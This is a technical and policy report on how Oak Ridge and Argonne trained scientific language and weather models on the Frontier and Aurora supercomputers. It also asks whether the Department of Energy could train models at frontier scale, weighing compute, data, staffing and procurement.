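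Operations per second are an even poorer measure for training, because a network that needs more arithmetic can score higher even if a smaller one would do the job as well. The measure also does not account for accuracy, which suffered in both the storm and CosmoFlow projects when the team used more of the machine. The MLPerf benchmarks use a better measure, the time needed to reach a set accuracy.

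The atom simulations did the most to change science. Researchers used the method to answer questions in chemistry and materials science that quantum calculations could not handle, and they did so without the record-breaking run. Livermore's surrogate models changed how designers judge a fusion experiment before firing the laser. The laboratories learned more about computing than about climate or cosmology from the storm and CosmoFlow runs.

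### Software and skills that carried over

For the storm project, the team rewrote part of Horovod, Uber's free software for training across many GPUs. In the original, one process coordinated all the others, which became a bottleneck on thousands of GPUs, so the team spread that coordination over a tree of processes. They also had GPUs combine their results within each node before sending anything over the slower network. Oak Ridge later applied the same principle on Frontier by keeping most traffic inside its nodes.

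GenSLMs used Colmena and Parsl, two programs that manage thousands of linked tasks on a supercomputer. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* describes a similar system for battery research that calculates the properties of some molecules, trains a network on the results, and uses the network to predict the performance of others.

The laboratories also trained scientists through online deep learning schools, according to Barcklay and Vu, writing for Berkeley Lab. Argonne, which had worked on CANDLE and GenSLMs, later started AuroraGPT. Its staff already knew how to prepare scientific data and keep thousands of GPUs supplied with it, but they still faced the problem of oversized training steps, which had hurt accuracy on Summit and Cori.

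## Foundation models built by the laboratories

GenSLMs, which researchers could adapt to new genes, was already a small foundation model. After ChatGPT appeared, the laboratories built two kinds of foundation models. Language models learned from scientific papers, often mixed with web pages and computer code, and could try to answer questions in many fields. Domain models learned from the data of a single field, such as decades of weather records, and made numerical predictions. The language models competed directly with AI companies' products, while the domain models competed with conventional simulations and a few specialized models from industry.

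### Oak Ridge's language models

Oak Ridge trained its first language models on Frontier. Its FORGE models of 2023 had up to 26 billion parameters and were trained on 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles. That averages about 1,300 tokens per article, so the team probably had little more than an abstract for most of them.

MatGPT was a smaller effort for materials science. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (Yin, Bose and colleagues, 2024) describes training six models, with 1.7 or 6.7 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens. The text came from 26.5 million abstracts and only 300,000 full papers, but the one collection that included full papers supplied more than half of the tokens.

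Training a 6.7-billion-parameter model took 16.5 hours on 256 effective GPUs, or about 530 node-hours, which a discretionary award could easily cover. The team used large batches of 4 million tokens to keep the GPUs busy, and a training method that scales the updates to the model's weights separately for each layer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a slightly lower final error than one trained by the usual method with batches of 1 million tokens. At this modest scale, the team avoided the loss of accuracy that large batches had caused on Summit and Cori.

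The team also tested whether MatGPT could help predict a material's band gap, the energy difference that largely determines how well it conducts electricity. An existing neural network predicted band gaps from the arrangement of the atoms, with an average error of 0.215 electronvolts. Adding MatGPT's numerical representation of the chemical formula cut the error to 0.197. Using MatSciBERT, an older and much smaller language model, instead of MatGPT cut it to 0.204, so more than half of the improvement did not require a model as large as MatGPT.

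### The plan for AuroraGPT

Argonne's AuroraGPT was the laboratories' most ambitious language model project. It began in March 2024 with eight working groups, and Argonne traces the idea to the 2023 report *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. The laboratory paid for the project from its own research funds (LDRD), according to a September 2025 talk published by ALCF, and INCITE supplied computing time. In its INCITE description, ALCF calls the project a pilot for the kind of general scientific models that FASST was meant to produce.

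Argonne planned a series of models, each larger than the last or trained on more data. It wanted to find out whether a model trained on web text would improve if its training data also included the full text of scientific papers and prose versions of scientific databases. The eventual goal was a model that could also handle other types of data and suggest new scientific ideas.

Argonne's own target was 400 billion or more parameters, but outside reports gave much higher figures. Thompson (2024), who tracks language models, listed a series of models of up to 2 trillion parameters, with 30 trillion tokens of training data.

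### From PDFs to training data

Argonne hoped to collect about 100 million scientific papers, many of which were missing from existing public collections. The team found that the two main collections used for open language models lacked as many as 80 percent of the papers from publishers such as the Association for Computing Machinery.

Most papers exist only as PDFs, which describe what a page looks like and are hard to turn back into running text. Small mistakes can change the science. "Hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism" differ by two letters but need opposite treatments. The best neural networks for reading page images manage only one or two PDFs a second on a node with four GPUs. Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025), in *AdaParse*, describe a program that uses such a network only where it is likely to help:

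1. A fast program, PyMuPDF, copies out any text stored in the file. It is 135 times faster than Nougat, a neural network that reads images of the pages.
2. Simple measures, such as the number of characters, show whether the copied text is usable.
3. A small language model looks at the text of the first page and predicts how accurately each program would read the document.
4. AdaParse ranks each batch of documents by the expected improvement and sends at most 5 percent to Nougat. It keeps PyMuPDF's text for the rest.

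The team trained the language model in step 3 on documents with known accuracy scores, then on the preferences of scientists who had compared versions of the same page. When several scientists judged the same pair, they agreed 82 percent of the time.

AdaParse was 17 times faster than Nougat on a single node. A simpler version parsed about 78 PDFs a second on 128 nodes of Polaris, an older Argonne supercomputer. At that rate, parsing 100 million papers would take 15 days, compared with about 145 days for Nougat.

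AdaParse was barely more accurate than PyMuPDF alone. On 1,000 ordinary PDFs, it scored 52.1 percent on a measure of how closely the output matched the true text, compared with 51.9 for PyMuPDF and 48.1 for Nougat. PyMuPDF was also about four times faster than AdaParse on 128 nodes. AdaParse's lead was still only 0.4 points after the team deliberately damaged the stored text in 15 percent of the files. For recent papers with clean text, Argonne could have used PyMuPDF alone and lost very little accuracy. The case for AdaParse is stronger for old scanned papers with no stored text.

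### Removing duplicates

The same paper often appears in several collections, as a preprint, a journal article and a web page. Repeated text wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorize it. Exact comparison misses most of these copies because each version differs slightly, so the usual method, MinHashLSH, detects similar documents instead.

It treats each document as a set of short phrases. The similarity J of two documents is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases across both. Suppose a computer puts all possible phrases in a random order and notes which of each document's phrases comes first. The chance that two documents have the same first phrase is exactly J. Repeating this with many random orders gives each document a short list of values, called its signature.

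The computer then divides each signature into b bands of r values and treats two documents as duplicates if at least one whole band matches. The chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 20 bands of five values, for example, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match 99.96 percent of the time, while two with a similarity of 0.3 match about 5 percent.

The hard part is storing the bands of every earlier document and searching them quickly. For 5 billion documents, the usual index would take up 277 terabytes. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with one Bloom filter for each band. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To record a band, the program calculates several positions from its values and sets those bits to one. If any of the bits for a later document's band is still zero, that band is new. If they are all one, the band has probably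 been recorded before. Other documents may have set those bits by chance, however, so the program will occasionally throw away a paper that has no duplicate.

LSHBloom processed 39 million academic papers 12 times faster than the usual method and used one eighteenth of the disk space, with almost the same accuracy. The tool is useful whichever model a laboratory trains, and a later revision of the paper cites the Genesis Mission's planned datasets as a reason it is needed.

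### Turning databases into prose

Argonne's data group aimed for more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and data, according to a December 2025 talk published by ALCF. If a full paper averages 10,000 tokens, 100 million papers would supply only 1 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from databases such as PubChem (chemical compounds) and UniProt (proteins).

A language model cannot learn much from millions of records written from the same template, because it tends to memorize the repeated wording. The team instead used existing language models to write a description of each record, which produces more varied text. ALCF found that the instructions had to require the model to keep to the facts in the record and consider every field, since it otherwise skipped some. The instructions also had to state the purpose of the data, because a virologist and a geneticist would describe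 the same record differently. However, any factual errors in the descriptions become training data for the new model.

### What Argonne trained

The team based its main model on the design of Meta's Llama 3, resized the inner layers to suit Aurora's Intel chips, and trained the model from scratch. It used its own version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, the program that Oak Ridge had moved to Frontier.

One early bottleneck was indexing the training data. Every training step draws text from many sources in fixed proportions, so the program first builds an index of where to find each piece. For 2 trillion tokens, this took an hour on a single processor, and the team had to wait again whenever it restarted a test. Spreading the job over many processors cut the wait to two minutes. Other problems were harder to fix. The software was new, other users' jobs could disturb the shared file system, and the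 training error sometimes jumped, which forced the team to go back to an earlier saved state.

By December 2025 Argonne had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using 64 of Aurora's more than 10,000 nodes. It had also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens, in separate runs on 256 and 520 nodes. The table compares these models with the plans. Its figure of 2 trillion tokens for the 400-billion-parameter model is an assumption based on ALCF's target for each model.

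| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B, trained | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B, trained | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Upper end of Argonne's plan | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Largest model listed by Thompson | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 |

The two trained models each needed the same amount of computing, about 3 percent of what AuroraGPT's 2025 INCITE award could supply. The 400-billion-parameter model would need 57 times as much, which fits within the 2026 award. Thompson's largest model would need about five times the total computing time that INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2026.

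*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) showed that Aurora can run larger models than Argonne's, including Intel's Mula models of up to 220 billion parameters. Argonne's 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT model was useful practice for a large project, but it was small by the standards of its time. Meta had trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly nine times as much computing.

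### Tuning and testing

A newly trained language model only continues text, so its developers must train it further to answer questions. Argonne first trained AuroraGPT to imitate good answers, then used pairs of better and worse answers to train it to produce responses more like the better ones. By September 2025 the laboratory offered four tuned versions. The names of at least two refer to public, general-purpose tuning datasets, and ALCF acknowledged that the team needed more conversations about science as training data.

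To test models as research assistants, the project developed EAIRA, which Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, built from four methods:

- **Multiple-choice questions** measure how much a model knows. They are quick to mark but reveal little about whether it can do research.
- **Open questions** require a worked answer. One set, SciCode, has 80 programming problems from science, divided into 338 smaller ones that software can check automatically.
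- **Laboratory-style experiments** follow a researcher who takes a real problem through several stages with a model and examines each answer in detail.
- **Field-style experiments** collect the judgments of many researchers working on their own problems, such as those at the 2025 AI Jam.

The last two are closer to real research, but they take up scientists' time and are hard to repeat exactly. Multiple-choice tests take less of that time and are easier to repeat, but they are less like real research. For a 2024 set of astronomy questions, for example, a Google model wrote all 4,425 questions from review articles, and people checked only 200 of them. About a year later, ALCF thought the best models had probably reached the limit of what the test could measure.

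Argonne used EAIRA mostly to study companies' models and does not appear to have published benchmark scores for AuroraGPT. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the added scientific text made the model better at science, which was one of the main questions the project was meant to answer.

### Adapting an existing model

Training a model from scratch gave Argonne full control over the data and let its staff learn every stage of the work, but most of the computing time went to general language skills that other models already had. Starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, takes less computing time.

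*AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes how a team took the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and continued its training on astronomy texts, using 184 nodes of Frontier. The team reported that the resulting model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in astronomy. This does not show that it could match GPT-4o at research in general, but it is a strong reason for a laboratory that wants a useful model in one field to adapt another developer's model.

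### Weather and climate models

The laboratories had more distinctive results with models specific to weather and climate. Most such weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre's forecasting program, IFS, calculates the weather from physical equations and is the usual benchmark.

| Model | Training data | Largest runs | Speed (AI exaflops) | Reported accuracy |
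|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, Oak Ridge | Ten sets of climate simulations, then ERA5 | 113 billion parameters on 49,152 effective GPUs of Frontier | 0.68, or 1.6 with 10 billion parameters | With 115 million parameters, up to 52% better than IFS at 14 days |
| ORBIT-2, Oak Ridge | ERA5 and US weather observations | 10 billion parameters on 32,768 effective GPUs of Frontier | 1.8 | With 126 million parameters, close match to US temperature and rain data |
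| AERIS, Argonne | ERA5, 1979–2018 | 80 billion parameters; fastest with 40 billion, on 120,960 GPU tiles of Aurora | 10.2 | Better than IFS's set of forecasts, similar to Google DeepMind's GenCast |

*ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes what was then the largest vision transformer. The model processes weather maps much as a language model processes text, and takes in 91 variables, such as temperature and humidity at different heights. The team trained versions with 115 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 113 billion parameters on climate simulations, but reported forecast accuracy only for the smallest.

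That small model forecast about as well as IFS one day ahead and up to 52 percent better at 14 days, measured by how well the predicted departures from normal weather matched the real ones. Conventional forecasts have little skill left after two weeks, so even a large percentage gain can be a small improvement in practice. At 30 days, the model was up to 9 percent better than ClimaX, an earlier AI model of the same size.

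Some evidence suggested that larger models learn more from each example. The 10-billion-parameter version needed 32,800 samples of real weather to reach a score that the smallest version reached after about 76,000. But it used roughly 87 times as much computation per sample, so reaching that score took about 37 times as much computation in total. Larger models therefore have an advantage only when data are scarcer than computing time.

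**ORBIT-2.** The second model adds detail to coarse climate data, rather than forecasting, so that planners can see what a regional change might mean for a valley or a city. The main obstacle is that a standard vision transformer compares every patch of a map with every other, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the work. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides the map into tiles and compares patches only within each tile. With N patches and T tiles, this reduces the work from N² to N²/T. If the tiles stay the same size as the map grows, the work grows only in proportion to N. Each tile also includes a strip of its neighbors, which prevents visible seams.

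The team ran a 10-billion-parameter version at high speed, but reported accuracy on real weather only for versions with 9.5 million and 126 million parameters. The larger of these accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in daily minimum temperature across the United States at a resolution of 7 kilometers, and 97.9 percent of the variation in rain. These scores overstate the model's accuracy because its input included a coarse version of the same observations that the team used to check its output. The team also tested the model on global rainfall without further training, and it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in satellite data. This result is more convincing because the satellite data came from a separate source.

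**AERIS.** Argonne's model produces a set of possible forecasts instead of one. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (*AERIS*, 2025) trained it to start from random noise and remove the noise in steps, guided by the current weather. The result is a map of how the weather will change over the next 6 or 24 hours. Starting from different noise gives a different but plausible forecast. If 40 of 50 forecasts show a heat wave, a forecaster knows that one is likely.

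AERIS also addressed the problem of training steps that contain too many examples. The Argonne team divided each weather map into small windows and spread them over many nodes, so hundreds of GPU tiles worked on a single example. The 80-billion-parameter version ran on 8,320 nodes with only 260 examples per step. The fastest run, with 40 billion parameters, used 1,960 examples per step.

That run reached 10.2 AI exaflops, about 20 percent of Intel's rated peak for the nodes it used. Aurora had achieved the same share of its peak on the mixed-precision benchmark. Hatanpää and colleagues give 38 percent because they assume a lower peak speed for the chips. At full speed, the whole training run would take about 15 hours.

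The team tested AERIS on weather from 2020, which it had kept out of the training data. For forecasts up to two weeks ahead, AERIS beat IFS's own set of forecasts and roughly matched GenCast. It kept producing realistic weather for 90 days, whereas GenCast becomes unstable after about two weeks at the same resolution. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day three months ahead, but a stable model can help estimate whether a season will be unusually warm or stormy. Of the three models, AERIS provides the best evidence that a laboratory could use a whole exascale machine and still compete with a leading company on accuracy.

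### The Trillion Parameter Consortium and the 2024 grants

Argonne and its partners also sought collaborators through the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which had more than 80 members by October 2024, including DOE laboratories, universities, foreign supercomputing centers and companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. The consortium organizes meetings, hackathons and a seminar every two weeks. These let groups share methods for building large scientific models but do not provide the computers or staff to train one. DOE later set up a separate consortium, ModCon, to build models for the Genesis Mission.

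On September 5, 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) announced its main grants for this kind of work, $68 million for 11 projects. Teams would study how scientific models improve as they grow, how to train a model on private data held by several institutions, and how to make AI use less energy. They would also apply AI to tasks such as automating laboratories and speeding up scientific programming. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had told the department to work on some of these subjects.

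The money was divided among 43 awards in 11 projects lasting up to three years, so an average award came to about $530,000 a year. Only $20 million was from that year's budget, and the rest depended on future decisions by Congress. Grants of this size can pay for research on methods and small models, but not for a team large enough to build a general model that competes with a company's.

### Who used the laboratories' models?

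Argonne offered AuroraGPT through the same service that runs models on its SambaNova chips. Users log in with a university or laboratory account, and the service passes each request to a model on one of Argonne's machines. It accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so scientists can reuse programs written for commercial models. Popular models stay loaded, so users don't have to wait in the supercomputer's queue.

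By September 2025 the service had handled more than 8.7 million requests and produced over 10 billion tokens, according to ALCF. It offered about 30 models. Besides the four versions of AuroraGPT, users could choose Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a 235-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Several of these other models could work through a problem at length before answering or use other software. ALCF listed neither ability for any version of AuroraGPT.

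Argonne does not appear to publish the number of requests for each model, but researchers had little practical reason to choose AuroraGPT unless they were studying how to build such models. Argonne's own staff mostly tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies when evaluating how AI could help with research.

In May 2026, Argonne formally launched its AI inference service as a contribution to the Genesis Mission. The service was built to deliver AuroraGPT and still offered it, alongside Google's Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reported that researchers at eight other DOE laboratories could also use the service.

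DOE took a different approach to its next language model, Genesis-Science-1, which it announced with the American company Arcee AI in the summer of 2026. DOE called it the department's first open-weight model for scientific research, although Oak Ridge had openly released MatGPT two years earlier. According to Arcee AI, Argonne hosts the website where universities, companies and laboratories can offer data and tests for the new model. Argonne's experience with AuroraGPT is directly relevant, since much of that project involved collecting scientific data and testing models.

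## Whether the laboratories could train frontier-scale models

By the end of 2025, the largest model that Argonne had trained for AuroraGPT had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading companies' models had. The exascale machines had enough memory for much larger models, and two experiments measured how well the machines could run them.

### Experiments on Frontier and Aurora

In Oak Ridge's 2023 test on Frontier, Dash and colleagues reached 32 percent of the chips' peak speed, or 61.2 trillion operations a second per effective GPU, with a trillion-parameter model. The team only wanted to measure speed, so the test could not show whether such a model would keep learning steadily for months.

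Intel's engineers went further on Aurora. Their April 2026 paper, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, describes the Mula family of models. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mula-7B has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. Intel trained it on 4 trillion tokens with 3,072 GPU tiles. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters on the same text.

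Mula-7B averaged 67.0 percent on nine standard tests, compared with 60.3 percent for the ordinary model. OLMoE, a public model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 68.5 percent after training on about 30 percent more text from the same collection. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Mula-7B scored 47.3 percent, while the ordinary model did about as well as random guessing. That Mula-7B nearly matched OLMoE is good evidence that Aurora's hardware and software could train a model correctly from start to finish. But by the usual formula, training Mula-7B took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than half as many as training AuroraGPT's 7-billion-parameter model.

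Intel also built a version with 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token, and ran it on between 384 and 12,288 tiles. The largest run used just under a tenth of Aurora, and each tile did about 90 percent as much work as in the smallest run. That figure is not comparable with Oak Ridge's 32 percent, which is a share of the chips' peak speed. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* does not give such a share. Intel trained the model on only 100 billion tokens, one fortieth of what it used for Mula-7B, because it wanted to demonstrate the method rather than finish the model.

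### Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism

Dash and colleagues combined three ways of dividing a large model's training among GPUs.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across several GPUs. The first part of a transformer layer relates tokens to one another through independent "heads," so each GPU can take some of them. The second part multiplies the data by two large matrices in sequence. The software splits the first matrix by columns and the second by rows, so each GPU can use its part of the first result directly in its part of the second multiplication. The GPUs then add their partial results together. When the team tested this method with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the eight GPUs of one node, speed fell each time they split the layers further. They used four GPUs per layer for the 175-billion-parameter model and eight for the trillion-parameter one.

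**Pipeline parallelism** assigns successive groups of layers to different GPUs. The software cuts the text for each training step into m pieces and passes them through p stages. In the simplest schedule, the ratio of idle time to working time is

(p − 1) / m

With 64 stages and 64 pieces, the GPUs would be idle for almost as long as they worked, so Oak Ridge used 1,600 pieces. But more pieces mean more text in each step. When the team kept the text at 128 samples per step, adding stages slowed the GPUs. Their speed held steady only when the text per step grew with the number of stages.

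**Data parallelism** runs several copies of the model on different text and averages their corrections. Oak Ridge's largest test had six copies of the trillion-parameter model. A variant called sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only part of the numbers on each GPU, which collects the rest when needed. Oak Ridge used the most limited form, which divides up only the running averages of past corrections.

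Mixture-of-experts models add a fourth method, which places different experts on different GPUs. Intel spread the experts in each layer of its largest model over the 12 tiles of a node and used eight pipeline stages. One copy of the model therefore occupied 96 tiles, and the largest run had 128 copies. Intel found it faster to send every token to all the tiles in the group than to send each token only to the tiles holding its experts. This moved more data, but Intel's communication software handled regular traffic better.

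Frontier was much less efficient with a mixture-of-experts model. *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 545-billion-parameter model, with 28.7 billion parameters active, on 1,024 of Frontier's GPUs. Three existing programs ran out of memory. The team's own program fit the model in memory, but the GPUs together performed only 10.44 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 10 trillion each, which is 5 percent of peak. Above 256 GPUs, exchanging tokens took more than ten times as long as usual. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the causes were longer routes between racks and congestion from other users' jobs. Reserving a machine for one training run would at least avoid the congestion from other jobs.

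Frontier might still be able to train such models despite the low figure, because they need far less arithmetic. Training this one on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about one nineteenth of what an ordinary model with 545 billion parameters would need. Even at 5 percent of peak, it would finish sooner than the ordinary model at 32 percent. Both estimates assume that efficiency would hold on many more GPUs, which the delays above 256 GPUs make doubtful.

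### The arithmetic for a whole machine

Dash and colleagues use the example of a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

If each of Frontier's 75,264 effective GPUs kept up the 61.2 trillion operations a second of the small test, the whole machine would do about 4.6 × 10^18. The training time would be

(1.2 × 10^26) / (4.6 × 10^18) ≈ 2.6 × 10^7 seconds

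or about 300 days. This is a best case, since the team measured that speed on only 4 percent of the machine. On the 3,072 GPUs they actually used, the run would take 20 years. Nobody knows how much efficiency Frontier would lose with 24 times as many GPUs working on one language model. If it lost half, the run would take 600 days.

Aurora might be faster. Argonne's weather model AERIS reached 10.2 × 10^18 operations a second on almost all of Aurora, and at that speed the same run would take about 136 days. But AERIS divides its work in a way that suits weather maps, so a language model might run more slowly.

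A run of this length would also have to survive constant equipment failures. To guard against them, Intel's software for Aurora keeps two saved states and overwrites the older one, so a crash during saving cannot destroy the only good copy. It also periodically saves the model's parameters alone, which takes an eighth of the space, so that engineers can go back further if training goes wrong. Each job starts with a few spare nodes. If a node fails, or keeps running but produces invalid numbers that could spread through the whole model, the software restarts the run with a spare in its place.

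The total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is no longer far beyond what companies use for a single model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the training of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes training after the first stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

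The table compares these runs. The last column assumes that all of Frontier works at 32 percent of its peak.

| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Time on all of Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-220B, partly trained | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 22 minutes |
| Mula-7B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 2 hours |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 5 hours |
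| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3 months |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Not published | Not published | Under 10^26 | Under 250 days |
| Oak Ridge's example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 300 days |

DOE owned machines that could have performed enough operations in most of a year to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models. The result would probably have been much weaker than those models. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low operation totals to fast progress in training methods, many of which companies keep to themselves. A laboratory using published methods would need more operations to reach the same ability. It would also need computing time for the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

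### Displaced science and scientific data

Running all of Frontier for 300 days uses about 68 million node-hours. INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours on the machine for 2026, with a median of 700,000 per project. Training a single trillion-parameter model would therefore displace almost 100 projects of that size. That could be reasonable if thousands of scientists came to depend on the model, but it is hard to justify if they could download an equally good one for free.

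The main constraint on data was the supply of scientific data in a form that a model could learn from, rather than ordinary text. Dash and colleagues mention a public text collection, RedPajama, with 30 trillion tokens, more than their example requires. In a May 2024 talk, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, the Argonne computer scientist Rick Stevens sketched a plan to prepare 1,000 trillion tokens of scientific data over five years, about 67 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3. Particle accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and nuclear reactors would each supply 100 trillion. Stevens warned that falling behind schedule on the data would delay the whole program.

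Most of those tokens would have to come from instruments and simulations, since scientific papers contain far too few. The token count is a poor measure of how much a model could learn. A simulation can produce trillions of numbers from a few equations and starting conditions, so a model may learn much less from a token of simulation output than from a token of well-written text.

*A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, advice to DOE on the Genesis Mission from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the need for cleaning or labeling data "now minimal," but Argonne's long work on AuroraGPT's training data suggests otherwise. The paper is more convincing about gaps in the data, citing estimates that scientists never publish about 80 percent of experiments that find no effect. A model trained on papers will therefore overestimate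 how often ideas work. The laboratories could supply some of the missing results from their own records.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The Oak Ridge and Intel experiments covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Companies have since put much more effort into later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

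Radar Digital's figures from Kaplan's post show how much this can matter. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between companies' models are rough because the evaluations used different settings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives similar evidence from a separate index, on which the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time, but the timing alone does not prove that these methods caused the change.

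A laboratory that copied a company's pretraining run would therefore still have much of the work left to do. Reinforcement learning also puts different demands on a supercomputer than pretraining does. The model has to generate a huge number of attempts one token at a time, which is more like serving a chatbot, so Oak Ridge's speeds do not predict how well Frontier would do it. The tuning ALCF described for AuroraGPT relied on example answers and pairs of better and worse answers. These can improve a model's style and helpfulness, but they do not let it practice on hard problems and have its attempts graded.

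The laboratories can help at this stage because their simulation codes can check whether a proposed material or reactor design obeys known physics, and their instruments can test it. The Foundation for American Innovation considers automated laboratories, where a model plans an experiment, runs it and judges its own performance, the most important priority for self-improving scientific AI. However, reinforcement learning needs a great many graded attempts, and a physical experiment may take hours or days, while software can check a piece of code in seconds.

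### Staff, pay and procurement

Meta listed 327 people as developers of Llama 3. Stevens showed the full list in his talk, next to AuroraGPT's eight working groups, and proposed 2,000 full-time staff for DOE's wider AI program. He argued that much of their work would be engineering and would need a formal project structure with schedules.

Lockwood doubted that laboratories rewarded this kind of work. Researchers there advance mainly by publishing papers and winning grants, so they spend time writing and sitting on review panels. AI companies usually value a useful feature more than a paper, and they have more engineers per manager. Lockwood gave no figures. The Exascale Computing Project is a partial counterexample, since its teams delivered working software to fixed targets. But that project took eight years and had its own budget and managers, whereas AuroraGPT relied on Argonne's internal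 research money.

Pay is another obstacle, even though the laboratories' contractors are free of many federal salary limits. The laboratories are funded mostly by fixed government budgets and cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company. When Lockwood explained why he left his DOE laboratory, he cited a growing gap between the department's supercomputing plans and the direction of the technology industry, but did not mention pay.

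A separate training machine would avoid displacing scientific work but would take time to buy. Oak Ridge took four years to go from Summit to Frontier, and Lockwood estimates that Microsoft made a similar jump in less than two. He asks what scientists could have achieved with a smaller Frontier in 2020 instead of the full machine in 2022. The answer is unclear for simulation, because a machine stays useful for many years. Delay harms AI training more, because a model can be outdated within a year.

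Lockwood also compares how an AI startup and DOE look to a supplier. The startup asks for a certain amount of computing and storage by a set date only weeks away, and can go elsewhere if the supplier is late. It expects the machine to run a single job for weeks at a time and may want newer chips after a year. DOE sends out dozens of pages of technical requirements and asks for prices on hardware that no company has firm plans to make. A supplier with limited staff has good reason to serve the startup first.

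### Stevens and Lockwood on public models

Stevens argued that DOE should build its own frontier AI systems because companies acting alone would not meet its scientific and national security needs. He also said that DOE produced more scientific data, classified and unclassified, than any other organization, and that a government needs experts who understand AI and do not depend on the companies that sell it if it wants to regulate the technology. He compared the effort to nuclear and high-energy physics, fields in which governments build machines too expensive for any university.

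His plan called for about ten frontier models a year. One of his slides equates 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, with running a 10-exaflop machine for 100 days. Ten runs of that size would take 1,000 days on one such machine, so DOE would need almost three machines running continuously to finish them in a year. That helps explain why he wanted a large set of new training machines, which he said were needed "to avoid cannibalizing" the leadership computing facilities.

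Lockwood thought DOE should not train frontier-scale models. In his view, its experts were confusing them with much smaller ones. They spoke of trillion-parameter models for science, but the successes they cited came from models with a few billion parameters that take a couple of hours to train. He considered the small models a good use of the department's data, but the large ones were extremely expensive, and companies were already building them on a scale that DOE could not match.

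Lockwood's main example is Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it in 54 days, and he estimates that Frontier would have needed at least three to six months, with the full machine running uninterrupted. Oak Ridge's measurements agree with the low end of that range, giving about three months at 32 percent of peak. At that rate, Frontier would perform 4.6 × 10^18 operations a second, while Meta's cluster averaged about 7.8 × 10^18 during training. Yet Lockwood puts the cluster's 64-bit speed at about 0.95 exaflops, below Frontier's 1.35. A trillion-parameter model would at least double the training time, and he called the loss to other science "staggering."

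He suggested distillation instead. A company's large model would write high-quality training examples, and the laboratories would combine these with their own knowledge to train small models on their own machines. The Foundation for American Innovation later recommended a similar approach for the Genesis Mission, in which companies' general-purpose models would use separate scientific models as tools. DOE could then improve either kind of model without retraining the other and limit full-scale training runs. But the foundation also recommended giving American companies preferential access to Frontier and Aurora for training, which could displace scientific work, as training a public model would.

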